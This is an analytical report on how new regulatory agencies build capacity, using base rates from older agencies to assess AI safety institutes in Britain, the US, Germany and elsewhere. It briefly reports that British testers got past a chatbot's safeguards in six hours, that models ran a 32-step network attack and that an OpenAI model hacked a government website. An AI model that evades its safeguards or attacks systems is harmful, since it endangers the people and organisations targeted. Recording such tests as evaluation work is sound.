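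Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission is a borderline case of reversal. It lost two-thirds of its staff between 2010 and 2018, but it kept bringing cases, and its 2018 budget was slightly above the minimum that a review had set in 2012. It shrank without reversing by the definition above, but it would count as a reversal if the definition were losing half the staff.

### The four kinds of agency compared

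| | Speed of spread | Typical lag to working capacity | Usual trigger | Commonest failure | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental ministries | At least 22 industrial countries in the 1970s; a second wave around 1990 | Unknown | UN conferences and democratic transitions, for founding; unclear for growth | Too weak to carry out environmental laws; in rich countries, later loss of staff | Poor: founding years, but staff numbers for few countries |
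| Human rights institutions | About 4 a year | Unknown; recorded abuse falls after about 5 years | Conditions for joining the EU; a change of regime | Sound legal basis, little power over the government | Good on legal design, poor on capacity |
| Data protection authorities | 3.3 new laws a year since 1973 | 3 to 10 years from law to first fine, in three countries | New European law | Too few staff, especially technical specialists | Fair: detailed surveys, mostly the authorities' own answers |
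| Competition agencies | Just under 4 new laws a year, 1990–2010 | Often 5 to 10 years to a first raid or major fine | A legal amendment or EU accession | Vacant posts and lost court cases | Best of the four, but few studies follow the same agencies |

The triggers and failures are judgements based on the cases, since no one has counted them. The lags measure different things, so they can't show which kind of agency develops fastest. Part of each lag can pass before the agency exists. For example, George Washington University's *World Competition Database* dates Bangladesh's competition law to 2012 but the formation of its commission to 2016.

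The agencies spread at similar speeds, except for the first wave of environmental ministries. Speed therefore can't explain much of the difference between kinds of agency, and it can't explain why Brazil's competition agency flourished while Paraguay's did not.

### What came before growth

A condition helps explain growth if it came before the growth and was missing where agencies stayed weak. Studies seldom check whether it was missing in the weak agencies. In this table, "supported" means some comparison between agencies or countries shows the expected difference, and "plausible" means the only evidence is single cases or general reasoning.

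| Condition | Environmental ministries | Human rights institutions | Data protection authorities | Competition agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers fixed in statute | Plausible | Supported for the power to handle complaints | Supported as a precondition | Supported as a precondition |
| Steady flow of cases | Plausible | Supported, by one pair of countries | Plausible, but can overload staff | Plausible |
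| Outside review with consequences | Supported for writing plans | Supported for legal strength | Plausible | Plausible |
| Earmarked income | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Plausible |
| Scandal | Plausible for founding | Plausible | Plausible | No evidence |

Statutory powers look more like a precondition for an agency's growth than a cause of it. Data protection authorities could not fine anyone until their powers took effect, but the Dominican competition agency had a statute and still could not open a case for years. Most environmental ministries also have a statute. Because nearly every agency has one, having a statute can't explain why only some agencies grew.

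An agency's legal form is linked to how long it survives. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) estimated that US federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 were about half as likely to be terminated if they were created by statute rather than by executive action. The statute itself may explain only part of this difference, because an agency that could win a vote in Congress probably had more supporters from the start. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) examined 723 British agencies that worked at arm's length from ministers and also found that some legal forms lasted longer than others.

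The two studies differ on whether a change of party affects an agency's survival. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency was founded. In the British data, a change of governing party made no difference.

A steady flow of cases gives an agency work and people who want that work done, as with Peru's ombudsman and merger control. But cases do not necessarily bring funding, and in Europe complaints crowded out data protection authorities' own investigations. Cases probably help an agency most when the people who bring them can influence its budget, as large companies often can.

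Outside review is the path supported by the widest range of evidence, and governments seem to produce whatever the reviewers check. Central and Eastern European countries were more likely to write an environmental plan when World Bank loans depended on it. Conditions for joining the EU strengthened the laws behind human rights institutions, and talks with the EU preceded South Korea's reform of its data protection commission. Countries hoping to join the EU were also changing in many other ways, so their stronger laws can't be credited entirely to the reviews.

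Accreditation of human rights institutions has milder consequences, mainly for their standing abroad. In one year the Asia Pacific Forum, a regional network, helped nine institutions under review. Sri Lanka's institution regained its A status, and Pakistan's received A status for the first time.

Institutions say that the reviewers' advice has led to improvements, but one example is weak evidence of increased capacity. In GANHRI's *NHRIs share experiences and insights on accreditation process*, the Bolivian institution says its preparation improved how it presented itself to the reviewers, and that this led to an A. It had already held an A since 2000, and it could have presented itself better without gaining capacity.

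The evidence for the other two conditions is weak. Merger fees help some competition agencies, but no study described here compares agencies that keep their fees with agencies that don't. The Snowden affair probably helped the Irish commission, but West Germany founded its environmental agency without an acute crisis. A fair test would also need to include scandals after which governments did nothing, which historians of agencies have little reason to write about.

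### Turning records into a base rate

The base rate is the share of agencies that passed the threshold within ten years of their founding, but many agencies are less than ten years old. An agency founded four years ago that hasn't passed yet could still pass in the next six years, so it can't yet be counted as a success or a failure. Statisticians call such a case censored. *Survival Analysis*, a textbook chapter, defines censoring as not knowing the exact time of an event, for example because the study ended first.

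The Kaplan-Meier method includes each agency for as long as its record lasts. For each year after the start, it calculates the share of agencies that did not pass that year, counting only those still being followed that had not already passed. Multiplying these yearly shares together gives the estimated share of agencies that had not passed by the end of a given year.

The grades of human rights institutions provide a real example, since GANHRI's November 2024 chart gives the dates of each institution's reviews. These dates show how long institutions that started with a B took to get an A. Since an A is weak evidence of capacity, the result illustrates the method but is only a rough proxy for growth.

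The chart contains 38 usable institutions whose first grade was a B. Dates with no letter beside them carry the institution's latest grade, according to GANHRI's 2021 edition. The commissions of Sri Lanka and Myanmar are left out. The chart gives Sri Lanka's a B in 2000, but it was downgraded in 2007 and so must have held an A before then. The chart gives no letter for Myanmar's. The calculation subtracts calendar years because some early entries have only a year.

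| Years since first B | Still B and being followed | Upgraded to A | Followed no further | Estimated share with an A so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 1 | 36 | 3 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 19% |
| 4 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 19% |
| 5 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 19% |
| 6 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 22% |
| 7 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 26% |
| 8 | 23 | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| 9 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 39% |
| 10 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 43% |

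In the first row, 37 of 38 institutions were not upgraded, and in the second, 33 of 36 were not. Multiplying those shares (37/38 × 33/36) gives 89% still without an A after two rows, so 11% have one. Continuing the calculation to year 10 gives 43% with an A. With so few institutions, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way.

Two cruder methods give different estimates. Fourteen of the 38 institutions (37%) got an A within ten years, but that figure counts recent arrivals, such as Turkmenistan's ombudsman, first graded in 2024, as failures. Excluding the eight institutions that still had a B but had not yet reached ten years gives 14 of 30, or 47%. That is too high because it leaves out young institutions that haven't been upgraded but keeps those that have, such as Iraq's and Cyprus's.

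Unlike a young institution, an abolished one can no longer get an A, so it should stay in the calculation as one that did not pass. The Dutch, Hungarian and Swedish bodies that left the list with a B are counted this way. However, all three countries set up new institutions whose first grade was an A. Following countries instead of bodies would raise the ten-year estimate to 46%, because Hungary's new institution got its A within ten years of the old body's B, though it has since lost that A.

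Institutions first graded recently seem to have worse prospects than earlier ones, which the method also doesn't account for. Of the 21 first graded before 2012, seven got an A within three years. Of the 12 first graded between 2012 and 2019, none got one within five, though four have since. Stricter reviews are one likely reason, and the later applicants may also have been weaker. Either way, 19% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that an institution graded B today will have an A in five years.

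The same chart records 102 bodies that have held a full A, and 19 of them (19%) had lost it or had it suspended at some point by November 2024. Eight of the 19 got it back after about two to eleven years. The 19% is a rough measure of reversal because it is not adjusted for time. Many of the other 83 have not held their A for long, so more of them will probably lose it eventually.

The grades come without staff numbers, so they can't be used to distinguish slow growth from growth after a trigger. Bradford and colleagues did ask competition agencies for staff and budget figures, but only for 1990, 1995 and each year from 2000 to 2010. An agency founded in 1991 therefore has figures for at most one of those years before it turned nine. Agencies founded from 2000 onwards, such as Albania's in 2004, would be more useful, though few had reached their tenth year when the data ended.

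### Errors that distort the rate

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman 1976) compared the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found only 27 terminations among several hundred agencies. This comparison is subject to survivor bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that are still around. As Lewis points out, an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1960 appears in neither year, so the comparison misses it.

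Lewis started from a list that included closed agencies and found that 251 of the 426 founded since 1946 were gone by the end of 1997. That is 59%, although his article says 62%. Some of the difference from Kaufman's result comes from definitions, since Lewis also counted an agency as gone if it had changed its name, location and functions but kept its staff. The closed agencies missing from Kaufman's data clearly contribute to the difference too.

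*Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) estimated that the risk of termination for US agencies is highest about five years after they start. Selecting only agencies that are already twenty years old therefore makes survivorship bias worse, because it excludes every agency that closed when the risk was highest.

Case studies have a similar bias even when every agency survives. An agency that slowly became effective makes a good article, and its staff can explain how it happened. A ministry that has done nothing for twenty years has few records and perhaps nobody who wants to be interviewed. Ten studies of recovery and two of stagnation may therefore reflect what scholars like to write about more than how often agencies recover.

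Lists can obscure agency closures and suspensions in less obvious ways. QoG's dataset records when countries founded environmental ministries but not when they abolished them. Our World in Data's *Countries with accredited independent national human rights institutions* (2025) gives each country a 0, 1 or 2 for each year, where 0 means no accredited status. In a single year's data, Niger's 0 looks the same as that of a country that never had an institution. Niger's commission had A status until 2023, when it was suspended following its dissolution. GANHRI's chart is better because it lists dissolved and suspended bodies separately, although its headline total of 118 leaves them out.

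When data are missing, it is safer to report a range. Bradford and colleagues obtained figures for 100 of the 116 jurisdictions with a competition agency. If 60 of those 100 passed a threshold, the share among all 116 would be between 52% (if none of the missing 16 passed) and 66% (if all of them did). The lower end is more believable, since agencies without records are probably weaker.

The choice of denominator can matter as much. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, gives a lower total than Greenleaf, who counts 172 countries with laws. A hundred working authorities would be 69% of 144 countries but 58% of 172.

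Rich countries tend to adopt first, so the longest records come mostly from them. In the accreditation example, only three bodies, from Slovenia, Austria and the Netherlands, have a record of twenty years or more without an earlier upgrade. Slovenia's ombudsman got an A after 20 years and Austria's after 22, which raises the estimated share of bodies upgraded from 43% in year 10 to 81% in year 22. Because that increase depends on so few bodies, all in rich countries, the 81% is not a reliable estimate of how many weak institutions eventually succeed. It is better to stop the calculation while a reasonable number of agencies remain, and to calculate separate rates for rich and poor countries if there are enough of each.

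A fall in abuse can also be mistaken for evidence of an institution's capacity when it results from a change of government. Grades can mislead too. Egypt's council went from B to A in about six months in 2006, the quickest of the 16 upgrades in the example. In late 2024 GANHRI's reviewers recommended downgrading it, but a year later it kept its A, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt’s National Council for Human Rights retains top UN accreditation status* (2025). Critics dispute that grade, while some capable institutions don't get an A because their founding law is flawed. Measuring capacity by filled posts and completed investigations instead of grades could therefore raise or lower the ten-year figure.

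## How AI safety institutes have developed since 2023

The four paths describe an agency ten years after its founding. The oldest AI safety institutes turned three in November 2026, so any path assigned to them now is provisional, but three years is long enough to assess their funding, specialist staff, powers and finished work. Much of this information is public for the British institute and some of it for the American one, but for most of the others even the budget is hard to confirm.

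### British funding

In June 2025 the British government's Spending Review, which sets budgets several years ahead, gave the AI Security Institute £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the sum as part of £2 billion for a national AI plan. The £240 million probably covers four years, at £60 million a year, because the trade publication Highways Magazine says the £2 billion runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Mint later wrote that the institute got the money in 2025, which makes it sound like one year's income. In June 2026 the institute's website put its funding at £66 million per financial year, so the Spending Review seems to have kept the budget roughly level or cut it slightly.

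More money followed in the autumn. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises an additional £120 million but doesn't say over how many years, although it gives a three-year period for a smaller grant to an institute that studies AI's economic effects. Starting from £60 million a year, the possibilities include:

- four years to March 2030: £90 million a year, an increase of 50%
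- three years from April 2027: £100 million a year, an increase of 67%
- a single year: £180 million, then back to £60 million

The last seems unlikely. It would also be the hardest to turn into capacity, because the institute could not promise new specialists a job beyond the first year.

The New York Times report on the institute, reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, gives a different total, £360 million of government money. That equals £240 million plus £120 million, but the report appeared five months before the Treasury's announcement, so its total must cover something else, perhaps money from before the Spending Review. The £66 million and £120 million figures come from the government, and the £240 million and £360 million figures come from press reports. The four-year period is an inference.

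### British staff and tests

The same New York Times report gives the institute roughly 100 employees, while the institute's own website lists more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The two counts may date from different times or cover different people. Neither count comes with a number of planned posts, so it isn't possible to check whether the institute has filled half of them, as the working threshold requires.

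Employees of the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far less than the multimillion-dollar packages that many of them turned down. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay. At data protection authorities, inexperienced recruits often left after three or four years, and the British institute's first recruits are just reaching that point. A count of its staff in 2027 or 2028 will therefore be a better measure of its capacity than a count today.

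The institute also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and it runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. According to the UK government, the project has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for about 60 pieces of research. The institute could lose OpenAI's funding in a dispute with the company, although that money doesn't pay the people who test OpenAI's models.

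The institute's output is substantial. The New York Times reports that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testers recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute published findings six days later. It keeps much of its research private, so a count of its publications would understate its work.

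It is harder to establish whether the tests make anyone safer. The head of the institute's testing team says that companies try to fix the faults and report back. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister told Parliament that testing had found many vulnerabilities. Both men work for the government that pays for the tests, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

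Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, objected in the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's work had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She also asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief. Her objection is a stronger criticism of British policy than of the institute, which concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of people. But it illustrates how an institute can do its assigned tests well while the public suffers from something it doesn't test for.

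### British access and political support

The institute has no regulatory powers, so its main task depends on what companies and the American government allow. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, and eighteen days of private negotiation followed. Chatham House called the American approach volatile in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written two days after Commerce lifted the restrictions.

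The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld in September, was the first major model to launch without the UK institute seeing it beforehand. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the claim without verifying it. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By October, the British minister was again announcing new tests.

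The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gives his example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested before release. The institute also had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos. That makes at least three of the four models for which the press clearly reported in 2026 whether it had early access. Four models are too few to calculate a rate, and journalists mostly write about access when there is a problem. Still, such a list is worth keeping for anyone following the institute, because a loss of access wouldn't show up in its budget or headcount. An American review could also do harm without leading to any refusal. If it takes three weeks and the company releases the model the day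 after it ends, the British tests come too late to change the release.

In Britain, the institute survived when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Burnham dissolved the science and technology ministry that housed it and merged most of the ministry into the business department. In Mol's account of environmental policy, such mergers left specialists without a ministry to defend them. The institute has done better so far. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that the AI minister now attends cabinet. The £120 million came three months after the merger.

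Its relations with Parliament are less comfortable. In September the Business and Trade Committee complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date eventually proposed fell in a recess. This was careless, because MPs are among the few people outside the government who might defend the institute's budget.

### The United States

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) describes an agency in trouble. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year with equipment and overheads (an invented but plausible figure), the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre's actual staff count is unconfirmed.

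The US institute has also changed its name twice. The second time was in autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump began to call AI "super intelligence". NIST, the standards agency that houses it, changed its web pages too. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a general page on AI with a new title.

In April 2026 the US government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The British institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to a senior post in the ministry in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, then took over temporarily. De Zoete was director by September 2026. Britain has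 had three directors in three years, so a count of directors would not distinguish the two cases, but the British institute had no long vacancy and kept publishing.

The American centre has stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The strongest argument against calling this a decline is that the US government seems to be testing more models than before. In May the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models. In September a senior official told Politico that reviewing American models before foreign partners saw them had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The centre is an obvious candidate to carry out these reviews, so it may be doing more work than ever and keeping the results secret.

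But the published reports on these reviews don't say that the centre conducts them. The administration has not released its AI security framework, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a letter from organisations on the left and right asking for its release. Intelligence or defence agencies could be doing most of the testing. In that case the government's capacity would have grown while the centre's shrank, much as Mexico's data protection duties continued after the authority that used to perform them no longer existed.

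The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions, so this is less certain than the budget or the vacancy. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money, though its budget hadn't changed by November.

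In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The director of national intelligence leads it together with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, which does not list the centre's director among them.

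Congress may be more helpful. The Democrats won both houses in November's elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party AI safety caucus in the House and a bill that would expand the reporting of AI incidents. Neither the caucus nor the bill gives the centre any money yet.

### Germany

Germany's National Security Council wants the country's institute to analyse what advanced models can do, work with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards with them. The stated aim is to judge how these models affect cybersecurity in Germany.

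According to The Decoder, the industry association Bitkom thought such an institute would need internationally respected specialists, salaries above the normal public pay scales, secure infrastructure and support from the top of government. The institute has that support, since the chancellor chairs the council that founded it. Whether it has any of the other three is unconfirmed, as are its budget and number of posts.

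The institute may not need much money at first. The BSI, one of its two host agencies, already employs security engineers, and a dozen of them with a good computing budget could run useful tests. But staff on loan keep their old jobs, and their managers can call them back. A line for the institute in the federal budget would be a better sign of progress than another announcement.

### The other institutes

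This table separates announcements from money, staff and work. "Unconfirmed" leaves open whether the thing exists.

| Body | Announced | Funded | Staffed | Producing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes; number unconfirmed | Yes: testing procedures, fairly light |
| South Korea | Yes | Unconfirmed | Has a head; number unconfirmed | Own tests unconfirmed |
| Singapore | Yes, as a new role for an existing centre | Unconfirmed | Through the existing centre | Agreed to build testing tools with Britain; results unconfirmed |
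| Canada | Yes | Money announced in April 2024; spending unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| France | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| India | Yes, according to the New York Times | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Australia | Yes; opened in 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Research agreement with Britain; own tests unconfirmed |
| Malaysia | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
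| Kenya | No institute confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| EU AI Office | Yes, with legal duties | Unconfirmed | Yes; number unconfirmed | Supervises and evaluates; number of tests unconfirmed |

The international network's guidance document doesn't help fill the last column, because two or three of the ten members that signed it could have written it all.

Australia has the clearest plan for drawing on another institute's capacity. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, a British government release of May 2026, describes an agreement under which the two countries' institutes will share information and research and may exchange staff. A small institute could learn a lot this way, but if the British institute loses access to a model, the Australian one may also lose its best source of information.

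South Korea's institute has at least become visible abroad. Its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, spoke to Yoo (2026) for *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* after national institutes met in Seoul in July. Delegates there wanted Washington to give them relevant information sooner, before it imposed any more restrictions like those on Mythos. The request shows how little leverage the institutes have, since even those with good testers depend on models that other countries can switch off.

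The EU is an exception because its AI Office has legal authority over developers. Yet in September, Anthropic gave access to Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than the AI Office, and by then the model was no longer the latest version. ENISA may have been a sensible choice for a model whose main danger is hacking, but the choice also fits the German worry that developers are wary of showing their models to anyone who can punish them.

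### Provisional paths

An agency counts as a shell until it passes the working threshold. The label is a weak criticism of agencies as young as the AI safety institutes. India's competition commission, for example, would have counted as a shell for more than six years. The label also does not indicate whether the government was sincere.

| Body | Path so far | Main evidence | Strongest contrary reading |
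|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Growth | Large technical staff, regular tests of leading models, new money | It started strong, so it tells us little about weak agencies; losing access could reverse its growth |
| United States | Reversal, with low confidence | No permanent director, no new publications, small budget | It may be testing more models in secret, or it may never have passed the threshold |
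| EU AI Office | Slow growth, with low confidence | Legal duties that require specialist staff | Its powers may have outrun its technical capacity |
| Japan | Slow growth, with low confidence | Published procedures within its first year | Writing light procedures takes few specialists |
| Singapore | Slow growth, with low confidence | An existing technical centre | The centre may be doing the same work under a new name |
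| South Korea | Shell so far | No confirmed tests of its own | Its head is active and the meeting in Seoul suggests real staff |
| Canada, France | Shell so far | No confirmed staff or tests | Both countries have strong AI researchers who may be working unnoticed |
| India | Shell so far | Little beyond its appearance on a list | It may have published work that foreign reporters missed |
| Australia | Shell so far | Opened in 2026 | British help and an incident at home could speed it up |
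| Germany | Shell so far | Borrowed premises, no confirmed budget | Its two hosts already employ specialists |
| Malaysia | Shell so far | Announced in July 2026 | It is only a few months old |

Kenya is missing because there is no confirmed founding to count from.

The British entry is the best supported but the least useful for a forecast about weak agencies. The institute inherited a working team on its first day, so it arguably belongs with the agencies that passed the threshold almost at once. It is also unclear whether its growth was slow or followed a trigger, because determining this requires staff numbers for each year.

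The table's seven low-confidence entries, out of twelve, do not necessarily mean seven failures, because most of them reflect work that is unconfirmed. Institutes that publish in English and attract foreign journalists have an unfair advantage, since their work is easier to confirm. Several of these entries could change with one good annual report.

### What moved resources in 2026

Governments seem to have responded fastest to new model capabilities. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Within about two months, the Trump administration was considering vetting rules, Germany had decided to found an institute amid public debate about Mythos, and the American government had cut off foreigners' access to the next version.

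Security incidents are the more obvious explanation for Britain's £120 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the announcement alongside security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic during testing, the hacking of an Australian government health statistics website by an OpenAI model, and newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. The PHP flaws forced governments and companies to shut down websites on 22 October. The Treasury announced the money on 24 October and had almost certainly settled the sum before then, so the earlier incidents are more plausible causes. The institute also had business support. The industry association techUK had asked for more money for it before the Budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

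The government promised the institute £240 million in June 2025, before Mythos and the incidents of 2026. If this and the later sum are both new commitments, two-thirds of the £360 million promised in those two years was not a response to those events. The government had already decided to fund the institute, and it promised more when the risks became visible.

Security agencies influenced where the money went. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, a change that DSIT (2025) called a reset, and its interim director came from GCHQ that autumn. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, describes a wider shift from safety towards security among the organisations that examine AI models. Security is easier to justify to a finance ministry, but it also brings competition. By techUK's count, the Budget put more than £415 million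 into AI security, including £120 million for the institute, or at most 29% of the total. Biosecurity got £165 million, and a new centre for finding computer vulnerabilities got £70 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate rogue AI agents. Some of these bodies will want to hire the same people as the institute.

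Imitation helps explain why some institutes were founded, but it explains little about their funding. The British institute's chief technology officer visited Australian leaders in 2025, and Australia had its own institute the following year. German industry also wanted a close copy of the British institute. Matching the British budget would have been a much stronger sign of learning, but neither the Australian nor the German government is known to have done so.

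The American centre's funding did not rise after the summer's incidents and was still $10 million a year in November. Yet American companies' models had caused the incidents, the press had covered them heavily, and OpenAI wanted the centre to be better funded. One explanation is political, since Trump dismissed the warnings about AI while Burnham was promoting his institute at the United Nations. Another is that the American government had probably fixed its annual allocation before the incidents, whereas Britain happened to have a Budget in October. The next American budget will be a fairer test of whether incidents lead to more funding.

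## Forecasting one institute from the precedents

Germany's institute is a good subject for a forecast because its future is so uncertain. It began work in August 2026 with people from two existing agencies and no confirmed budget, but Germany is rich and its chancellor supports the institute. The older agencies can provide a starting probability that it will grow, with more weight given to the kinds that resemble it more closely.

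### How well the older agencies fit

The last column of this table shows whether the remaining difference should make the institute stronger or weaker than the older agencies it most resembles. The entries are judgements.

| Feature | Germany's institute | Closest older agencies | The difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it oversees | A few developers, mostly American and Chinese | Data protection authorities, especially Ireland's | Growth |
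| Statutory powers | None | Human rights institutions that can only recommend | Weakness |
| Flow of cases | New models, but no complaints or compulsory filings | Competition agencies that review mergers | Weakness |
| Outside pressure with consequences | An international network that grades nobody | Human rights institutions | Weakness |
| Scarce specialists | Needed for almost all its work | Data protection authorities | Weakness |
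| Companies' consent | Needed to test most leading models before release | Human rights institutions, which need ministries to cooperate | Weakness |
| Pace of change | New capabilities every few months | Data protection authorities | Growth in funding, weakness in skills |
| Number of adopters | About a dozen | Environmental ministries in the early 1970s | Growth |

A human rights commission investigates the government that pays for it, so ministers have a reason to keep it weak. German ministers have little to fear from an institute that finds faults in American models, but they also have little influence over the companies that build them. The Decoder points out that these companies have close ties to their home governments and that EU countries depend on them as long as Europe builds no frontier models of its own.

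The institute rests on a decision by the National Security Council and has no statute. In Lewis's data on American agencies, those without a statute had a higher risk of termination. Parliament could still give the institute powers. In October, BSI head Claudia Plattner told *Der Spiegel* that voluntary commitments were not enough and that somebody had to check whether developers follow the rules, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. If the institute did this checking, it would have steady work and legal authority, but developers might stop showing it unreleased models. The BSI has described the institute as non-regulatory, so the checking would more likely go to another body.

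Like mergers, new models arrive on the companies' timetable and need quick assessment. But developers don't have to wait for the institute's verdict, so they have little reason to want it well staffed. The institute might find other supporters, since the government wants it to pass security findings to businesses and civil society. A power company that used such a finding to avoid an attack would have a reason to defend the institute's budget.

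Pressure from Parliament is more likely to matter than pressure from abroad. On 13 November the Bundestag debated a Green motion to turn the institute into a capable and independent testing body and to give the BSI more staff and money (*Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, 2026). The motion then went to committee. Opposition motions seldom pass, but they force ministers to explain in public what they have done.

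Hiring may be the hardest part. German law generally forbids bodies that depend on federal money to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues describe an exception for SPRIND, a government-owned company that funds risky inventions. SPRIND can decide for itself to pay more when it has compelling reasons, and it can carry 30% of its yearly federal funding into later years. With a budget of €50 million, the institute could use the same rule to keep €15 million for a specialist it could not recruit until January or for computing it did not yet need. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a company of this kind, but they stress that the freedoms would come from the law that sets it up, not from its legal form.

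The need for companies' consent has no close precedent, since most data protection authorities and competition agencies can demand documents. OpenAI, at least, seems willing to consent. In August its Irish subsidiary declared in Germany's public register of lobbyists that it was lobbying for a German institute and offering its experience from abroad (Lobbyregister, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts*, 2026). The declaration required very little of OpenAI, and a company may well prefer voluntary testing to regulation. OpenAI's consent may also not be enough, as the British institute learned when the White House asked developers to withhold new models.

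The small number of adopters is mildly encouraging. Twelve industrial countries had an environmental authority after the first rush of the early 1970s. They were mostly rich countries with serious pollution, and several of their authorities became large. Perhaps governments that join a trend early are serious about it more often than those that join late, but the staff records from that period are too incomplete to confirm this.

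### Whether the institutes are a case of diffusion at all

One could object that these precedents are the wrong ones. World polity theory describes states that copy agencies whether or not they need them, but Germany's institute came from a security council that wanted to know what advanced models mean for the country's cybersecurity. A government that fears an attack on its banks wants an institute that works, and one without the capacity to do its job would not reassure it for long. A dozen adopters, most of them rich, are also too few to show that every modern state feels obliged to have an institute. If fear explains the institutes better than imitation does, rates taken from agencies that governments founded partly for show will be too low.

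However, the forecast could hold even if world polity theory is false, because it requires only older agencies that governments announced before looking for staff, whatever their reason. A government that creates an agency out of fear has the same pay scales and budget calendar as one that wants to impress its neighbours.

Germany's motives also look mixed. The council's decision fulfilled a promise Germany had made in Seoul in May 2024, more than two years earlier, which is slow for a government acting out of fear alone. When the institute opened, Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said it would help Germany catch up internationally in AI (dpa-AFX, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*). That sounds more like competing with other countries than defending against an attack.

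Part of the objection is right, because fear of cyberattacks does seem to bring in money. The draft federal budget for 2027 gives the BSI €153.7 million for one category of specialist spending, €58.4 million more than in 2026. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) interprets this 61% increase as a sign of the agency's growing duties. But the money goes to an established security agency. The institute might benefit through its host, or it might have to compete with its host for the same engineers. The fair response is to keep the older agencies as precedents and test how much adding a class of security bodies would raise the forecast.

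### A question with a clear answer

The forecast is about whether Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute, or its legal successor, will meet two conditions. It must have at least 40 filled technical posts of its own on 31 December 2029, and its staff must have completed at least three tests of advanced AI models during 2029.

These rules settle the likely disputes:
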